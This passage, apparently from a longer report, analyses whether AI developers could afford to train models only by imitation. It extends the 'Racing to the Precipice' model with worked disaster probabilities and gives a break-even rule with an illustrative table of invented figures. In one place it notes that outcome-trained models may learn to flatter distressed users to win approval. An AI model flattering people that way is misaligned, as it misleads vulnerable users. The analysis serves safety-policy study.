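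Prices also fall fastest for the cheapest models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that they halve every 1.1 years, compared with every 1.55 years for mid-priced models, while flagship prices show no steady decline. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others, so a developer that gave up reasoning would have to sell where prices are falling quickly. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that customers with simple needs will move to cheap open models and those with valuable work will stay with premium ones. An imitation-only developer would then have to compete with both kinds of model.

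### A race in which one team accepts a handicap

The demand evidence treats rivals as fixed, but rivals respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of companies racing to create the first very powerful AI. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- μ is the highest capability a team can have. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
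- s is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it isn't, it causes a disaster and everyone gets 0.

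Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which is worth ε × s × e/μ to it. It also raises the chance of causing a disaster if it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.9, each team chooses s = 0.56 and the chance of disaster is 44%. With five teams, it is 78%.

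If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its precautions according to its lead, Δ:

s = Δ / e

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5, so Δ is 0.3, and e is again 0.9. The leader chooses s = 0.33. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its precautions to about 0.03, and a 3% chance of success is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins, with a 67% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, two informed teams face a 63% chance of disaster, compared with 44% for teams that know nothing about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising. It is a concern for the AI industry, which constantly publishes its rankings.

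Their paper doesn't cover a team that accepts a fixed loss of capability, but it is easy to add one. Let the leader train only by imitation, lose an amount p of its capability and have a 95% chance of a safe result. The runner-up then has to choose between winning with precautions just below p − Δ and getting 0.95 × (1 − e) from the leader's success. It lets the leader win as long as

p ≤ Δ + 0.95 × (1 − e)

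With the numbers above, the leader can give up at most 0.395 in capability. If imitation lowers its capability by 0.35, the runner-up lets it win and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 5%. If imitation lowers it by 0.5, the runner-up overtakes with precautions of just under 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, so too large a sacrifice makes everyone less safe. A company can give up roughly its lead, plus a bit more if its rivals wouldn't much mind it winning.

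If the runner-up accepts the handicap instead and loses 0.35 in capability, the leader can raise its precautions to 0.65 and still win, which lowers the chance of disaster to 35%. A company that is already behind can therefore reduce the risk by switching to imitation training, even though it has no chance of winning.

Three changes to the model increase the handicap a developer could accept. The first is to lower the enmity, e. In a real market the loser keeps some customers, as open-weight models do, so losing is less bad than the model assumes. With e = 0.5, the leader could give up 0.775.

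The other two came up in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*. One reader argued that a system needs some safety to work at all. If customers refuse to use any AI with precautions below 0.3, the runner-up in the example can't overtake a leader that gives up 0.5, because the runner-up's best score is 0.2 and the leader's is 0.3. Another suggestion was to add a government regulator. If the regulator required precautions of at least 0.8 from every team, the leader could give up its entire capability advantage and much more without losing.

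Among other simplifications, the model has only one race, whereas a company that sells AI products competes again every few months. In practice, losing a round costs the company revenue, which it can weigh against the harm avoided.

### A break-even rule

A developer should be willing to accept a gap if the profit it loses is smaller than the cost it avoids. For a given use of AI, the largest acceptable gap is

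acceptable gap in months = A / (R × m × k)

R is yearly revenue from that use if the developer trains on outcomes. Each month of lag reduces revenue by a share k, and m is the share of the lost revenue that would have been profit. A is the yearly cost avoided, which is the reduction in the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the cost of that failure.

For a company that cares only about profit, A includes the damages and fines it would pay and the business it would lose. For a company that cares about everyone, A also includes the harm to other people. The share k depends on how many customers have needs that the weaker model can't meet. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) similarly ties the price of a token to the number of customers whose minimum quality the model reaches.

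The following figures are invented to show how the rule works. Each use brings in $1 billion a year, half of which is profit. The figures in brackets show the results if the developer also counts harm to others.

| Use | Revenue lost per month of lag | Cost avoided per year | Acceptable gap, acting alone | Acceptable gap, rule for all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 0.5% | $25 million ($75 million) | 10 months (30) | 20 months (60) |
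| Regulated professional advice | 1% | $120 million ($220 million) | 24 months (44) | 48 months (88) |
| Long software tasks | 4% | $100 million ($300 million) | 5 months (15) | 10 months (30) |

The last column assumes that if no firm could offer a reasoning model, half of the lost customers would stay with the imitator because they had nowhere better to go, and the other half would stop buying. For comparison, the actual gap is 17 to 20 months.

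**Conversation.** Evidence on translation and roleplay suggests that people who want to talk to a chatbot are fairly tolerant of a weaker model. The table is based on the assumption that imitation lowers the yearly chance of a scandal costing the company $500 million by 5 percentage points, for instance because a model that never learned to win users' approval is less likely to flatter someone in distress. A company that counts only its liability could accept a gap of 10 months, which is too short to justify training by imitation alone. The acceptable gap rises to 30 months, which is long enough, if the company also counts $1 billion of harm to users. Under a rule that applied to all firms, liability alone would just about justify imitation.

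**Regulated professional advice.** A bad answer can lead to a lawsuit, so A is larger here. The table assumes a 10-point lower chance of a $1.5 billion failure, less $30 million because a weaker model makes more ordinary mistakes. This is the best case for imitation, but the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the extra mistakes cost $100 million, the acceptable gap shrinks to 10 months. Aubakirova and colleagues found that customers pay high prices per token for help with health and finance, probably because they want accuracy. If that makes k 2% instead of 1%, the gap halves to 12 months. A firm that has a professional check every answer could lose fewer customers and catch more mistakes. A rule for all firms matters less here than elsewhere, though it would protect the developer if the less favourable assumptions hold.

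**Long software tasks.** A developer could not accept an 18-month gap in this market even if imitation lowered the chance of a failure by 10 points and the developer counted the failure's $2 billion of harm to others as well as its own $1 billion liability. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November, and its buyers want models near the frontier. A rule for all firms would double the acceptable gap, but that would make an 18-month gap acceptable only if the developer counted harm to others. Fradkin found that some new models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, attracted new demand rather than taking it from rivals. If demand for long software tasks works the same way, most buyers would go back to human programmers, and a rule would recover less than the table assumes.

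The values of k are the least certain part, and they may understate how much revenue a developer loses by lagging. Open-weight models are only about four months behind but earn a small share of revenue. If each month of lag costs 10% of revenue in software, the acceptable gap falls to 2 months, or 6 if the developer counts harm to others.

Long-term infrastructure commitments reduce the gap a company can accept. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, and must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. If a company spends half of its revenue on serving customers and can't cancel 80% of that spending, losing a dollar of revenue reduces its profit by 90 cents instead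 of 50. The acceptable gaps in the table then fall from 10 months to 5.6 for conversation and from 5 to 2.8 for software. A company that is short of chips can avoid this by selling the spare capacity to someone else.

Investors also expect growth. Peterson calculates that to justify their spring 2026 valuations, OpenAI would need about $1.3 trillion in yearly revenue within ten years and Anthropic about $1.5 trillion, assuming that investors want a 15% return and that a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash. More generous assumptions reduce these figures to $347 billion and $386 billion, but Anthropic's revenue would still have to grow by 23% a year for a decade. An imitation-only developer with lower costs and a smaller valuation might face less pressure, and could be a new company rather than one of the current leaders.

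### A laboratory's own research

The rule works differently when the developer uses its model to build the next one, because the gap then compounds. Suppose a reasoning model makes a laboratory's research 1.5 times as fast in the first year, and each year's better models multiply the pace by another 1.5. Suppose an imitation-only model gives a factor of 1.2 instead. Measured in years of progress at the pace before either model arrived, the laboratory using the imitation-only model would be 0.3 years behind after one year, 1.1 years after two and 2.8 years after three.

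Suppose the laboratory earns $50 billion a year, half of it profit, and loses 2% of its revenue for every month of progress it is behind. It would give up about $1.8 billion of profit in the first year, $6.7 billion in the second and $16.5 billion in the third, or $25 billion in total. If imitation lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, the catastrophe would have to cost the company more than $800 billion for the trade to break even. Investors valued OpenAI at about that much, $852 billion, in March 2026.

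A company's own liability can never justify sacrificing more than everything it has, because it can't lose more than that. But the harm to others has no such limit. If a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, lowering its yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 billion a year, more than the average loss in this example. The company's interest and everyone else's therefore differ most in research.

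The gap might compound more slowly than this. Epoch AI did find signs that AI is speeding up work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. But Epoch also warns that millions of automated researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results, in which case the faster laboratory would get less from its better model.

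A rule for all companies would remove most of the gap in research, but only if it covered internal use. If the rule banned only the sale of reasoning models, companies could still use them to design their successors. The 2024 proposal by Cohen and colleagues to ban building dangerous long-term planners would cover internal use, but a model trained on short research problems might not count as a long-term planner.

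Foreign laboratories would also have to comply, since a compounding gap would soon favour any country whose laboratories didn't. The same problem would affect the three commercial uses. Customers of an American imitation-only model could switch to a Chinese open-weight reasoning model at a fraction of the price, and no government can recall the copies already downloaded. If the rule stopped new reasoning models everywhere, those copies would not improve, and imitation-only models would eventually catch up.
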